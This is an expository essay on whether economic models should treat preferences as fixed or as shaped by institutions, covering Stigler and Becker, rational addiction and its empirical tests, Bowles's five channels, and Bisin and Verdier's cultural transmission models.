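# Fixed and changing preferences in economic models, and how socially created goals become ends in themselves

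## What economic models assume about desires

In economics, a preference is a ranking of options that, together with a person's beliefs and constraints, explains what that person chooses. Most economic models take preferences as given. The economist writes down what people want, adds prices, incomes and rules, and works out what they will do. Critics, many of them economists, object that markets, schools, clubs and governments create many of the wants that these models start from. The dispute matters for prediction, because a policy that changes what people want can have effects that nobody could predict from their old wants. It also matters to anyone who judges a policy, or an AI system, by how far it gives people what they want, because a policy or system that shapes those wants also changes the standard it is judged by.

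### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

A utility function represents a preference ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers bundle *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million, because only their order matters. Economists call such a function ordinal. Order is not enough when a choice involves risk, since the appeal of a gamble depends on how much better the prize is than the alternative. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out how to build a cardinal function for such choices, in which the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter. In a game, meaning any situation in which one person's best choice depends on what others will do, a payoff function gives the utility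 each player gets from each combination of the players' choices.

Utility once meant something like satisfaction. The economist Paul Samuelson removed that meaning in 1938, and for theorists who follow him, a person's utility is whatever their behaviour shows they consistently act to bring about. "People maximise their utility" then becomes true by definition, as these theorists intend. A utility function summarises a pattern of choices without giving a reason for it, so greed, duty, habit and love of a football club can all produce the same function.

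Preferences do have to be consistent. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little each time to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and would end up with the original item and less money. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of how economists deal with unstable preferences, Jacobs (2016) reports a good deal of resistance to this argument. One objection is that the victim may notice what is happening and stop trading. Completeness can also fail, since a person may find two options impossible to compare and pick one at random. In laboratory experiments, people break these rules at substantial rates.

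These assumptions restrict the form of preferences but leave their content open, so any consistent set of wants counts as rational. By these standards, a man who would rather see his club win the league than keep his job is as rational as one who would rather keep the job.

### Why economists took wants as given

The practice is older than economics as a discipline. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) traces it to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 asked his readers to imagine men "sprung out of the earth" like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. Hobbes wanted to know how one person could come to rule another from such a start, and upbringing would have distracted from that question. Bowles calls the image a fiction. He argues that it greatly simplifies economic theory and that most economists who inherited it have not asked how people come to want the things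 they do.

Lionel Robbins wrote the practice into the definition of economics. Earlier English economists had described the subject as the study of the causes of material welfare. Robbins (1932), in *The Subject-Matter of Economics*, the opening chapter of his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, pointed out that a theory of wages has to cover orchestra players as well as sewage collectors, and that orchestras have little to do with material welfare. He argued that scarcity gives a choice its economic aspect, and that economics studies behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". *The Origins of Lionel Robbins’s Essay on the Nature and Significance* (Howson, 2020) describes this as still the most widely used definition of the field. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, even Gary Becker adopted it, though his mathematical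 style was far from the Austrian school, to which Robbins was then close.

If economics is about means, it should not choose among ends. Robbins illustrated this with a community devoted to coarse pleasures that a preacher like Savonarola converts to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. Robbins saw this as only a change in demand, which economists can analyze with the same tools as before.

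Robbins left wants unexplained but did not claim that they are fixed, since the sybarites' wants change completely in his example. An exogenous preference is one that the modeller takes as given, and it may still change for reasons outside the model, as when a preacher comes to town. An endogenous preference is one that something inside the model produces or changes, such as an institution, the person's own past choices or other people. If the quarry owners had paid for the preacher, his sermons would belong inside the model, and an economist who recorded only the shift in demand would have left out its cause. George Stigler and Gary Becker later defended the stronger claim that tastes do stay fixed.

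In a passage that Jacobs quotes, Milton Friedman wrote that psychologists should study how wants form and that the economist's task is "to trace the consequences of any given set of wants". He held that economists should judge an assumption by the predictions it yields, however unrealistic it looks. Economists also have a practical reason to assume stable tastes, since they can use buyers' measured responses to past prices to forecast responses to future ones only if tastes change little in the meantime.

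Economists can leave the study of how wants form to psychologists as long as the taxes, markets and employment rules that economists study do not themselves shape wants much. If they do, Bowles argues, economists who ignore this can neither accurately predict what a new policy will do nor coherently evaluate it. How much these institutions shape wants is an empirical question that Friedman's argument alone cannot settle.

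### A supporter and his ticket

A supporter is deciding whether to go to a match. The ticket costs £20, his team has a 0.5 chance of winning, and seeing a win is worth £*a* to him. If nothing else about the afternoon matters to him and he values a gamble at its average return, going is worth £0.5*a*. He therefore goes if 0.5*a* is more than 20, which means *a* must be more than 40. If *a* is 10 he stays at home, but if it is 50 he goes, and would pay up to £25 for the ticket.

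A modeller in the standard tradition takes *a* as given and asks what happens when the other numbers change. If the price falls to £4, the man with *a* at 10 goes to the match, because an expected 5 beats 4. A man with *a* at 30 stays away at even odds but goes once he believes the chance of a win is 0.7, because 21 beats 20. Either man may miss the match because he has to work on Saturdays. In these cases a price, a belief or a constraint changes what the men do, but not how much they care about winning. Bowles uses aspirin to illustrate the difference between preferences and beliefs. He takes it because he dislikes pain and believes that the little white object will relieve it. If someone convinced him that it was chalk, he would stop taking it but dislike pain just as much.

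If the man with *a* at 10 gets free tickets for a whole season, he goes to every match. Anyone who put any value on a win would do the same, so his attendance that year doesn't show that his preferences have changed. The following August, the price returns to £20. In a model with fixed preferences, *a* is still 10 and he stops going. An endogenous model adds an equation for how *a* changes. If, for instance, each match he attends raises *a* by 2, twenty free matches take it from 10 to 50, and he buys a ticket. Optimism about the team cannot explain the purchase, because with *a* at 10 even a certain win would be worth only half the price to him.

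Real cases are less clear-cut. Over the season he may have made friends in the stand, so his ticket now gets him company as well as the game. He may also have learned to understand the game better. Jacobs notes that people who learn from experience may be unable to tell whether they have gained new information or a new preference, and an economist observing them can hardly tell any better.

### Loyalty belongs in the payoffs

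The supporter faced a fixed price and fixed odds. When the outcome also depends on another person's choice, modellers have to put wants into the payoffs, and they often leave some out.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player who cares only about his own earnings does better by defecting, whatever the other player does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two such players therefore both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

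Readers often conclude that game theory assumes selfish people. But a player's utility function has to represent everything the player cares about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy insists, and if the players value each other's well-being the payoffs must already reflect it. The earnings 3, 0, 5 and 1 are the true payoffs only for someone indifferent to his partner. For a loyal player, who adds his partner's earnings to his own with a weight *w*, the payoffs look like this:

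| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 + *w* |

Against a partner who defects, cooperating is better if 5*w* exceeds 1 + *w*, which requires *w* above 1/4. Against a partner who cooperates, it is better if 3 + 3*w* exceeds 5, which requires *w* above 2/3. The dilemma therefore disappears once *w* reaches 2/3, because cooperating is then at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does, and strictly better with any more loyalty than that. If *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3, the player does better to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, which makes this a different game from the original dilemma.

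The concern must be for the partner's aims in particular, because general goodness is not enough. The encyclopedia gives the example of two saints who care nothing for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta, and the other wants to feed the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give the most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and the least if each names her own. These payoffs put the saints in a prisoner's dilemma despite their selflessness.

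Players who want to avoid the bad outcome must therefore try to change the game or escape it by "turning themselves into different agents". Armies have had reason to try both. A soldier in the line may reason that his own contribution will hardly affect the battle and that he is safer running away, but if all his comrades reason the same way, the line collapses. For most of history armies executed deserters, which made running at least as dangerous as standing but did not change the soldier's feelings for his comrades. Drill, shared hardship and regimental colours might instead strengthen those feelings and so raise *w*. In a standard model, the modeller supplies *w* as a number, high for some soldiers and low for others. In an endogenous model, the modeller would have to explain how service in the regiment raised it.

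### Created targets and the persistence test

Regiments and football clubs also give people something to want that was not there before. A league title exists because somebody founded a league and wrote its rules. A university can rank eleventh in the world only after somebody has published a ranking. Nations took longer to form and involved far more people, but people still had to think of themselves as members before anyone could want the nation to be great. Goals that exist only because people set them up can be called created targets, and nobody is born with them. According to the psychologists whom Bowles cites, humans are born with a few likes and dislikes, such as a liking for sweet tastes and a dislike of pain, and acquire almost all their other adult tastes later.

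Anyone who would rather not explain wants can treat a created target as an instrumental end. The supporter may want the title for what it brings him, such as excitement, company and something to boast about at work. The league has then given him a new way to get things he already wanted. But if he wants the title as a final end, for its own sake, the people who set up the league have added to his basic wants.

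Robbins considered the same question about money, which is also a human invention. He argued that people seek money for what it will buy, and that only the miser, a "psychological monstrosity", wants to accumulate it without limit. In a footnote, he granted that gaining the power to buy things may itself become an objective, and that this would affect the economic system. He did not pursue the point because, in his view, economics takes all ends as given.

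Behaviour inside an institution is poor evidence of whether the institution has changed what people want, because it also sets the rewards and penalties there. Bowles treats preferences as reasons for behaviour, including values, habits and addictions as well as tastes, and a reason has to last over time and carry across situations if it is to explain anything. So if an institution has changed someone's preferences, and not just their behaviour, the new preferences must help explain what the person does outside that institution. The person must have internalised them, which means that they now pursue a goal without the outside reasons that first led them to follow it.

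Evidence about schools, rankings, invented groups and nations must meet this criterion, the persistence test, as must evidence for the five channels through which Bowles thinks economic institutions shape preferences. The supporter passes if he pays £20 after the free tickets run out, and passes more convincingly if he moves abroad and gets up at four in the morning to watch. The soldier passes if he stands by his comrades even when he would not be shot for deserting. A saleswoman fails if she chases first place in the office ranking while it carries a bonus and forgets about it the week the bonus ends, because she was responding to an incentive.

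A goal can outlast the rewards that first encouraged it without being a final end. The supporter abroad may watch to have something to talk about with his brother. He may also keep watching after the free tickets stop because he has become skilled at following football, rather than because he has come to love the club. But a study that measures people's loyalty to a group only while the group still rewards them has not shown that their preferences changed.

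## The case for treating tastes as fixed

The supporter who buys a ticket after his free season may have learned to follow football without coming to love the club any more. George Stigler and Gary Becker, economists at the University of Chicago, thought explanations like this could replace almost all talk of changing tastes. Their 1977 paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. The title comes from the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes, which people usually take to mean that tastes are arbitrary and reasoning cannot change them. Stigler and Becker preferred to read it as meaning that nobody argues over tastes for the same reason that nobody argues over the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone.

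### An argument about method

Treating tastes as fixed pushes economists to look for explanations they can test. Suppose that families in one town eat out twice as often as families in the next. An economist who assumes that both towns have the same tastes has to look for another cause. For example, wages might be higher in the first town, so that an evening spent cooking costs a family more in lost earnings. This explanation may be wrong, but economists can check it. Attributing the difference to a greater love of restaurants would end the inquiry, and the same kind of answer could be given for any other difference between the towns.

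Stigler and Becker call appeals to taste "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis is stuck. One puzzle they discuss is why so few Jews farmed. Reuben Kessel had suggested that because persecution often forced Jews to flee, they would invest in skills, which they could take with them, rather than in land. His explanation relies on a hidden cost of farming, where others might have assumed a dislike of it.

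Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove directly that tastes are fixed, because this is a claim about the world and not a proposition in logic. They also admit that it does not yet explain some things, such as inflation. They ask readers to judge the claim by its results. Their article takes behaviour often cited as proof of changing tastes, including addiction, habit and the response to advertising, and tries to explain it with fixed tastes and to derive new predictions. This is a fair standard, but meeting it would not show that tastes are as fixed as their comparison with mountains suggests. Looking for explanations in prices and incomes before turning to tastes may be good practice even if tastes sometimes change.

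### How listening makes music cheaper

The search for hidden prices needs a theory of where they hide. In the textbook account, households get utility from the things they buy. In Stigler and Becker's account, they get it from "commodities" that they make at home out of purchases, time and skill:

*U* = *U*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₘ), where *Z*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ, *S*, *Y*ᵢ)

Here *Z*ᵢ is a commodity such as a good dinner, *X*ᵢ is the groceries, *t*ᵢ is the hours, *S* is the cook's skill and *Y*ᵢ is any other inputs. The commodity itself isn't sold in shops, but it has a "shadow price", the money and time the household gives up to produce one more unit. Two families with the same tastes and the same shop prices can face different shadow prices because one cooks better.

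The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he treated this as a change in the man. Stigler and Becker treat it as a change in price. The commodity is music appreciation, *M*, and a listener produces it at age *j* from time and musical skill:

*M*ⱼ = *M*(*t*ⱼ, *S*ⱼ), where *S*ⱼ = *h*(*M*ⱼ₋₁, *M*ⱼ₋₂, …, *E*ⱼ)

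Skill depends on past appreciation and on education, *E*. This skill is consumption capital, a stock of experience that makes later consumption more or less rewarding while tastes stay the same. The shadow price of appreciation is the value of the time it takes, less the value of the time that today's practice will save later:

π = *w*/*MP* − *A*

where *w* is the hourly wage, *MP* is the extra appreciation that another hour produces, and *A* is the future saving.

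For example, a listener's utility might be 72√*M* + *Z*, where *Z* is the money she has for everything else, and her time might be worth £12 an hour. This example leaves out *A* for simplicity. At first an hour of listening produces one unit of appreciation, so each unit costs her £12. The value to her of one more unit is 36/√*M*, which equals 12 when *M* is 9, so she listens for nine hours a month. A year later her skill has doubled. A unit now takes half an hour and costs £6, and 36/√*M* equals 6 when *M* is 36, so she listens for 18 hours. Her utility function has not changed, although someone who saw only the hours would say that she had grown fonder of music.

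Whether listening time rises in this model depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity someone wants rises when the price falls by one per cent. Hers is 2, which makes her demand elastic. With an elasticity of one half, the same halving of the price would raise her appreciation from 9 to only 12.7 units. Because she is now twice as skilled, she could produce that in 6.4 hours, so she would spend less time listening than before.

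The model also predicts that listening will grow more with exposure among the young, who have more reason to build up skill because they have more years left to use it. If schooling helps people acquire musical skill, educated people should also consume more "good" music, which Stigler and Becker drily define as the music that educated people like.

### Heroin and the direction of cause

For heroin, the effect of past consumption is reversed. The commodity is euphoria, and past euphoria reduces the capital available to produce it, so each dose produces less than the last. Stigler and Becker call such an addiction harmful, meaning only that consumption now makes later consumption more costly, not that the user is unwise. Their model implies that a user who foresaw the consequences and took the drug anyway would be worse off if someone stopped him. Others who foresee the same consequences may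 never start.

The table compares the listener, after her skill doubles, with a user whose capital has halved. It assumes that each starts by producing nine units of the commodity from nine hours or nine doses.

| | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity ½ |
|---|---|---|
| **Music appreciation** | 9 → 36 | 9 → 12.7 |
| **Hours of listening** | 9 → 18 | 9 → 6.4 |
| **Euphoria** | 9 → 2.25 | 9 → 6.4 |
| **Doses of heroin** | 9 → 4.5 | 9 → 12.7 |

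Euphoria has become twice as expensive, so the user gets less of it however elastic his demand is. But if his demand is inelastic, he gives up so little euphoria that he needs more heroin than before to produce the rest.

Stigler and Becker argued that heroin use grows with exposure because the demand for euphoria is inelastic to begin with, reversing the common view that addicts ignore price because they are addicted. They concluded that taxing harmfully addictive goods or imprisoning dealers would reduce addicts' use relatively little and would mainly take resources away from the addicts.

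This explains how one person's use can climb without a change in tastes, but it explains differences between people less well. The elasticity of demand for euphoria comes from the utility function, so if two people with the same income, prices and experience have different elasticities, their tastes differ. Stigler and Becker had proposed to do without such differences. They wrote that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

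### Habit, advertising and an editor's complaint

The same approach explains habit as a way of saving effort. Suppose that a shopper spends time worth *C* on finding the cheapest supplier of something she buys regularly at a price of about *p*, and that the bargain she finds gets worse at a rate δ with each purchase. Stigler and Becker show that her costs are lowest if she searches once every √(2*C*/δ*p*) purchases. If a search costs her £4, the item costs £2 and the bargain worsens by 1 per cent with each purchase, she should search once every twenty purchases. Between searches she goes back to the same shop, which may look like habit. Old people may keep their customs when the world changes because they have fewer years in which to benefit from learning new ones.

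In Stigler and Becker's model, advertising changes what buyers think they are getting, whereas John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that it creates wants. A household that buys a quantity *x* of a product gets *Z* = *g*(*A*)*x* of the commodity it wants, where *A* is here the amount of advertising. The shadow price of the commodity is therefore the product's price divided by *g*. Suppose the commodity is prestige, which costs £100 a unit whether people get it from cars, furs or jewellery. If buyers believe that a bracelet provides two units, it will sell for £200. If advertising persuades them that it provides three, the price will rise to £300, although they want prestige no more than before. Their belief may be true or false, since the model covers knowledge "whether real or fancied".

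In the standard analysis, a firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing by advertising. Here the jeweller gains, even though rival sources of prestige hold the price of prestige at £100. The more elastic the demand for his prestige, the more he gains, because he can supply more of it without lowering its price. Stigler and Becker offer this as evidence that they have done more than change the vocabulary. The result depends, as they note, on their assumption that a firm facing strong competition can still differentiate its product.

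In April 1976, before the article appeared, the editor of the *American Economic Review* wrote to Stigler and Becker that the section on advertising was the most interesting and original part, but that the sections on addiction, habits and fads were weaker because they did not seem to produce "any conceptually refutable hypotheses". The table above shows why someone might think so, since some combination of elasticity and capital fits whether use rises or falls with experience.

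The published article contains a partial reply. Economists can measure elasticity independently by observing how much purchases fall when the price of an input rises. In the model, growing use implies elastic demand if the addiction is beneficial and inelastic demand if it is harmful. If a drug's effect weakened with use and demand for it was elastic, but people still took ever larger doses, that would contradict the model. But Stigler and Becker suggest using elasticity to decide whether an addiction is harmful. An economist who does so needs separate evidence of how experience affects the user in order to test the model.

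Stigler and Becker's more general reply is that the effects of prices and incomes follow known rules, above all that people buy less of something when it costs more, while changes in taste have "endless degrees of freedom". This is the best argument for their method, because it shows that explanations based on price can be proved wrong. To test them, economists needed a sharper prediction, which Becker supplied eleven years later.

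### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, put past consumption directly into the utility function. Utility at any moment is *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*), where *c* is current use of the addictive good, *y* is everything else and *S* is the stock left by past use. The stock grows with use and fades at a rate δ:

d*S*/d*t* = *c* − δ*S*

For a harmful good such as cigarettes, a larger stock of past consumption lowers utility or earnings. It can also raise the value of the next cigarette relative to going without, so a heavy smoker may enjoy smoking less than he once did but miss it more. The user knows all this, counts the full price of a cigarette as the shop price plus the future harm, and chooses the plan that gives him the most utility over his life.

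Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads him to use more later, a relation known as adjacent complementarity. Near a steady level of use, this holds when

(σ + 2δ)α꜀ₛ > −αₛₛ

The term α꜀ₛ measures how much the stock adds to the value of current use, and −αₛₛ measures how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows. The person discounts the future at rate σ. Impatient people are more prone to addiction because they give less weight to the growing harm.

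When complementarity is strong, small differences between people can grow into large ones. Suppose that half of a smoker's stock, *S*, fades each year and that his best plan is to smoke 0.55*S* − 0.5 units a year. With a stock of 10 he smokes 5, which replaces the half that fades, so his stock stays the same. With a stock of 12 he smokes 6.1, his stock rises to 12.1, and next year he smokes a little more. With a stock of 8 he smokes 3.9, his stock falls to 7.9, and he is on his way to quitting. A bad year that raises his stock from 8 to 12 can therefore make him a permanent smoker when he would otherwise have quit, even though his utility function hasn't changed. Becker and Murphy suggest that the stress of fighting in Vietnam got some soldiers addicted to drugs in this way, though they note that most veterans who became addicted there ended their addiction after coming home. With even stronger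 complementarity, the best way to quit is to stop at once, and they use this to explain why people give up strong addictions by going "cold turkey".

Economists have most often tested the theory's prediction about future prices. A smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year expects to smoke less then, so he cuts down now because a habit built up this year will be of less use to him. A smoker who forms habits without looking ahead responds only to present and past prices. The theory therefore does rule something out, contrary to the editor's complaint. If foreseeable price rises never affect current use, people are not rational addicts in this sense.

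Becker and Murphy also reversed the 1977 forecast about law enforcement. They expected a lasting price rise to greatly reduce the use of an addictive good in the long run, because each cut in use makes the next one easier. They therefore expected severe punishments to reduce the demand for heroin substantially. Both theories hold tastes fixed, but their forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about how past use affects present use. The success of either forecast would therefore be weak evidence that tastes are fixed.

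### Cigarettes, milk and trending data

Becker and Murphy cited the response to the United States Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health as early evidence that smokers look ahead. They cite an estimate that health information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent by 1975. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 had fallen by over a third, although the worst harm to them lay decades away. This is good evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future. But it is little evidence about whether tastes can change, because the report changed what people believed about cigarettes.

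Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman then tested the theory on yearly cigarette figures for the American states from 1955 to 1985. The standard equation for such tests is

*c*ₜ = α₀ + α₁*c*ₜ₋₁ + α₂*p*ₜ + α₃*c*ₜ₊₁

in which consumption this year depends on consumption last year, the current price and consumption next year. A positive α₃ is supposed to show that people look ahead. Since next year's consumption may itself depend on this year's, the three economists used past and future prices and taxes to isolate its effect. They found a positive α₃, and a string of later studies of cigarettes and other substances agreed.

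Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, got the same result when they extended the data to 1997, but then showed that it was fragile. Of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures had enacted only eight a year or more in advance, so smokers could hardly have been responding to next year's tax. Trends could also explain the result. If taxes rise gradually in states where smoking is becoming less popular, high taxes next year will go with low smoking this year even if no smoker thinks ahead. When Gruber and Koszegi allowed each state its own trend, the estimated effect of future prices shrank to less than its margin of error.

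Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction*, applied the standard test for rational addiction to goods that nobody thinks addictive and found apparent addiction to milk, eggs and oranges. In their Canadian data, milk even appeared more addictive than cigarettes. Their simulations showed that the test can give such false results when consumption changes slowly, because each year's consumption then resembles that of the years before and after it, even if consumers are not looking ahead.

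*Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2021) defends the theory by replacing next year's consumption in the equation with future prices. This version could distinguish foresight from persistence in simulated data, and on the same Canadian figures it classed cigarettes as rationally addictive but no longer did so for milk, eggs or oranges. Its criterion for foresight is loose, however, because buying *more* before a price rise also meets it, and shoppers can stock up on any product that keeps.

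Gruber and Koszegi had already found a cleaner test for cigarettes, using the months between the enactment of a state tax rise and the day it took effect. Sales rose in those months because people hoarded. In California, they jumped from 6.68 packs per head in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before a 25-cent increase. To measure smoking itself, they used American birth records, which cover about four million births a year and, in most states, report how much the mother smokes. Mothers smoked less after a rise was announced but before it took effect, and this result held after allowing for state trends, which had undone the earlier result.

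Some smokers do look ahead, but Gruber and Koszegi argued that this does not establish the rest of the theory, because smokers who lack self-control can look ahead too. Such a smoker would rather not smoke next month, but his preference reverses when next month comes, whereas Becker and Murphy's addict carries out whatever he planned. Gruber and Koszegi showed that both kinds of smoker would cut down before a tax rise, and they could not tell the two apart from their data. Other evidence favours the kind who lack self-control. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said that they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent of those had quit by then.

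### Announcing the future in an experiment

Experimenters can avoid the trouble with trends by telling some people, chosen at random, about a future change. In *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017) gave households in rural West Bengal soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded each use. Monitoring households and giving them feedback raised handwashing by 23 per cent, and the effect lasted after the monitoring stopped. The researchers told one group two months ahead that monitoring was coming. These households washed 39 per cent more than households that did not expect it, and the gap widened as the date approached, which is consistent with people building the habit in preparation.

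Households that expected their payments for washing to triple did not prepare in this way. Hussam and colleagues reply that the tripling raised washing by only 8 per cent, so they had little to prepare for.

That reply does not apply to smartphones. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and offered a random group of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over three weeks. The offer reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, so past use does increase present use, as Becker and Murphy supposed.

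Participants had learned of the bonus three weeks before it began. Rational addicts would have started cutting down straight away, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut down by only 12 per cent of the amount a fully forward-looking model implied, and possibly not at all. Ignorance of the habit does not explain this, because they had predicted quite accurately how the bonus would affect their use after it ended.

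Allcott and colleagues also gave some participants a tool for limiting their own screen time, which in most cases they could not override immediately. Although nobody paid them to use it, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the experiment ended. The addict in Becker and Murphy's model would have no use for such a tool, because he never expects to want something later that he would forbid himself now.

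## The case that institutions and upbringing shape tastes

Stigler and Becker's music lover and Becker and Murphy's smoker both start with a utility function already in place. Economists on the other side of the dispute want to know how people acquire those functions. Herbert Gintis took up this question in the early 1970s. He showed that extra schooling raises earnings almost as much among people of equal cognitive skill as it does overall, which suggested that schools also form character traits that employers pay for. Bowles, who often worked with Gintis, extended this work in 1998 to markets, firms and families.

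An invented case shows why Bowles thinks fixed preferences mislead economists about policy. A government considers selling farmers crop insurance for £40 a year. Each farmer would pay at most £30, so an economist who treats preferences as fixed forecasts that nobody will buy it. The government makes the insurance compulsory instead. After ten years of steady income, the farmers dread a bad harvest more than they used to, and each would now pay £50. If the government then makes the scheme voluntary, everyone stays in, contrary to the forecast. The economist also has trouble saying whether the scheme was worth having, because each farmer loses £10 a year by his old preferences but gains £10 a year by his new ones. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* (2002) contains a full model of an economy in which exposure to market risks forms people's attitudes to risk.

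### Bowles's five channels

Bowles describes five ways economic institutions may change preferences: by framing choices, altering motives, affecting which norms spread, setting people's daily tasks, and changing how children learn.

Experimenters often study framing with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues made the game resemble a market by calling it an exchange and giving the proposer's role to people who did well in a trivia quiz. Proposers offered significantly less than they did when the experimenters chose them at random and told them only to divide $10. The same happened in the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. A market frame therefore changes behaviour, but this evidence does not pass the persistence test. Bowles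 writes that he knows of no evidence that people keep making such choices once the frame is gone.

Rewards may alter people's motives. William Upton studied 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver and offered money to some of them. The offer made those with a strong record of giving substantially less likely to donate. Bowles notes that close supervision and deadlines seem to have similar effects, so the problem is not limited to markets.

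Markets also affect how much people gain from good character. In Thailand, wholesale buyers can easily check the quality of rice, and they buy it from strangers. They cannot judge the quality of raw rubber when they buy it, so they buy from people they trust. A reputation for honesty is therefore worth more to a rubber seller than to a rice seller. Bowles argues that where traders meet briefly and anonymously, honest people gain little from their honesty, so fewer people will imitate them. He calls this a conjecture, because testing it properly would mean comparing whole populations that rely on markets to different degrees.

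The best evidence in his survey concerns daily tasks. Melvin Kohn and colleagues surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland. Men who used their own judgement at work also valued independence more in their children and in their leisure. Independent men may seek out independent jobs, but when Kohn's team followed people over time, they found that jobs also changed personalities. Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were experimenting with job design. When workers' jobs became more passive or more active, their leisure and political activity changed in the same direction. The pattern was statistically significant in eight of nine groups. These workers changed outside the workplace, as the persistence test requires, but they still held the jobs that had changed them.

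How people make a living also affects how they raise children. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that they could predict fairly accurately from the economy alone whether adults trained children to comply or to assert themselves. The way people's neighbours make a living matters too. Robert Edgerton found that farmers in mainly herding tribes valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes.

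Bowles concedes that little of this evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. He also says nobody knows how long such traits last after people leave the setting that formed them.

### Why minorities keep their traits

Edgerton's farmers could have learned their values from their parents or from their neighbours. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model how the two influences combine. Everyone has either trait A or trait B, which might be two religions or two attitudes to risk, and everyone has one child. The child takes the parent's trait with probability *d*, and otherwise copies someone at random from the whole population. If a share *q* of the population has trait A, then from one generation to the next that share changes by

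*q*(1 − *q*)(*dA* − *dB*)

where *dA* and *dB* are the probabilities for the two kinds of family.

Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 have trait A, and that *dA* is 0.5 and *dB* is 0.3. Of the 200 children with A parents, 100 pick up trait A at home and 20 of the remaining 100 pick it up outside. Of the 800 children with B parents, 240 pick up trait B at home and 112 of the remaining 560 pick up trait A outside. The new generation has 232 people with trait A, so the trait's share has risen by 0.032, which is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2.

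In Bisin and Verdier's model, the two probabilities change because parents choose how hard to try to pass on their trait. If the probabilities were fixed, trait A would spread until nobody had trait B. Parents care about their children but judge the children's choices by the parents' own preferences, which Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy". A devout mother wants a devout child even if the child would be content without religion. Passing on a trait takes time and money, and the effort is wasted on a child who would have picked up the same trait from the neighbours. Parents in a large majority can therefore rely mostly on society to pass on their trait, while parents in a small minority cannot.

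For example, the cost of effort might rise with its square, and A parents might mind having a child unlike themselves somewhat more than B parents do. With suitable numbers, *dA* is 0.6(1 − *q*) and *dB* is 0.4*q*:

| Share with trait A | *dA* | *dB* | Change in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.08 | +0.064 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.36 | −0.027 |

If both traits are present at the start, the population moves towards 60 per cent A and stays there. Parents on both sides then keep making efforts that cancel out. If they all cut back equally, each generation would turn out the same with less effort, so Bisin and Verdier call the outcome inefficient.

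Minority traits do not survive in every version of the model. If parents can pass on their trait directly only when the first role model their child meets outside the home shares it, minority parents' efforts have little effect. If parents in both groups care equally about passing on their trait, whichever trait starts below half then dies out. In another paper from the same year, Bisin and Verdier (2001) found that if parents were empathetic enough to judge their children's lives by the children's own preferences, the population would end up with a single kind of preference.

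The model fits the survival of ethnic and religious traits over many generations. Bisin and Verdier, in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, give this survival as the motive for much of the research. But the model assumes that two traits already exist and takes as given how much parents mind a child who differs from them, so it explains how a community keeps its preferences but not how anyone first came to have them. Institutions also don't change in the 2001 model, although newer work on long-run growth, which Bisin and Verdier (2025) discuss in *Economic Models of Cultural Transmission*, lets culture and institutions change together.

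### Preferences that pay because others respond to them

A preference can also spread because the people who have it prosper. In a 1987 article on whether *homo economicus* would want a utility function with a conscience, the economist Robert Frank argued that people with a conscience can do better materially than people who care only about their own gain. As Jamison (2011) explains in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, Frank's point was that people who are prone to guilt, and can show it, can make commitments that others believe. A businessman might lend to such a person without a written contract and refuse a cleverer borrower with no conscience.

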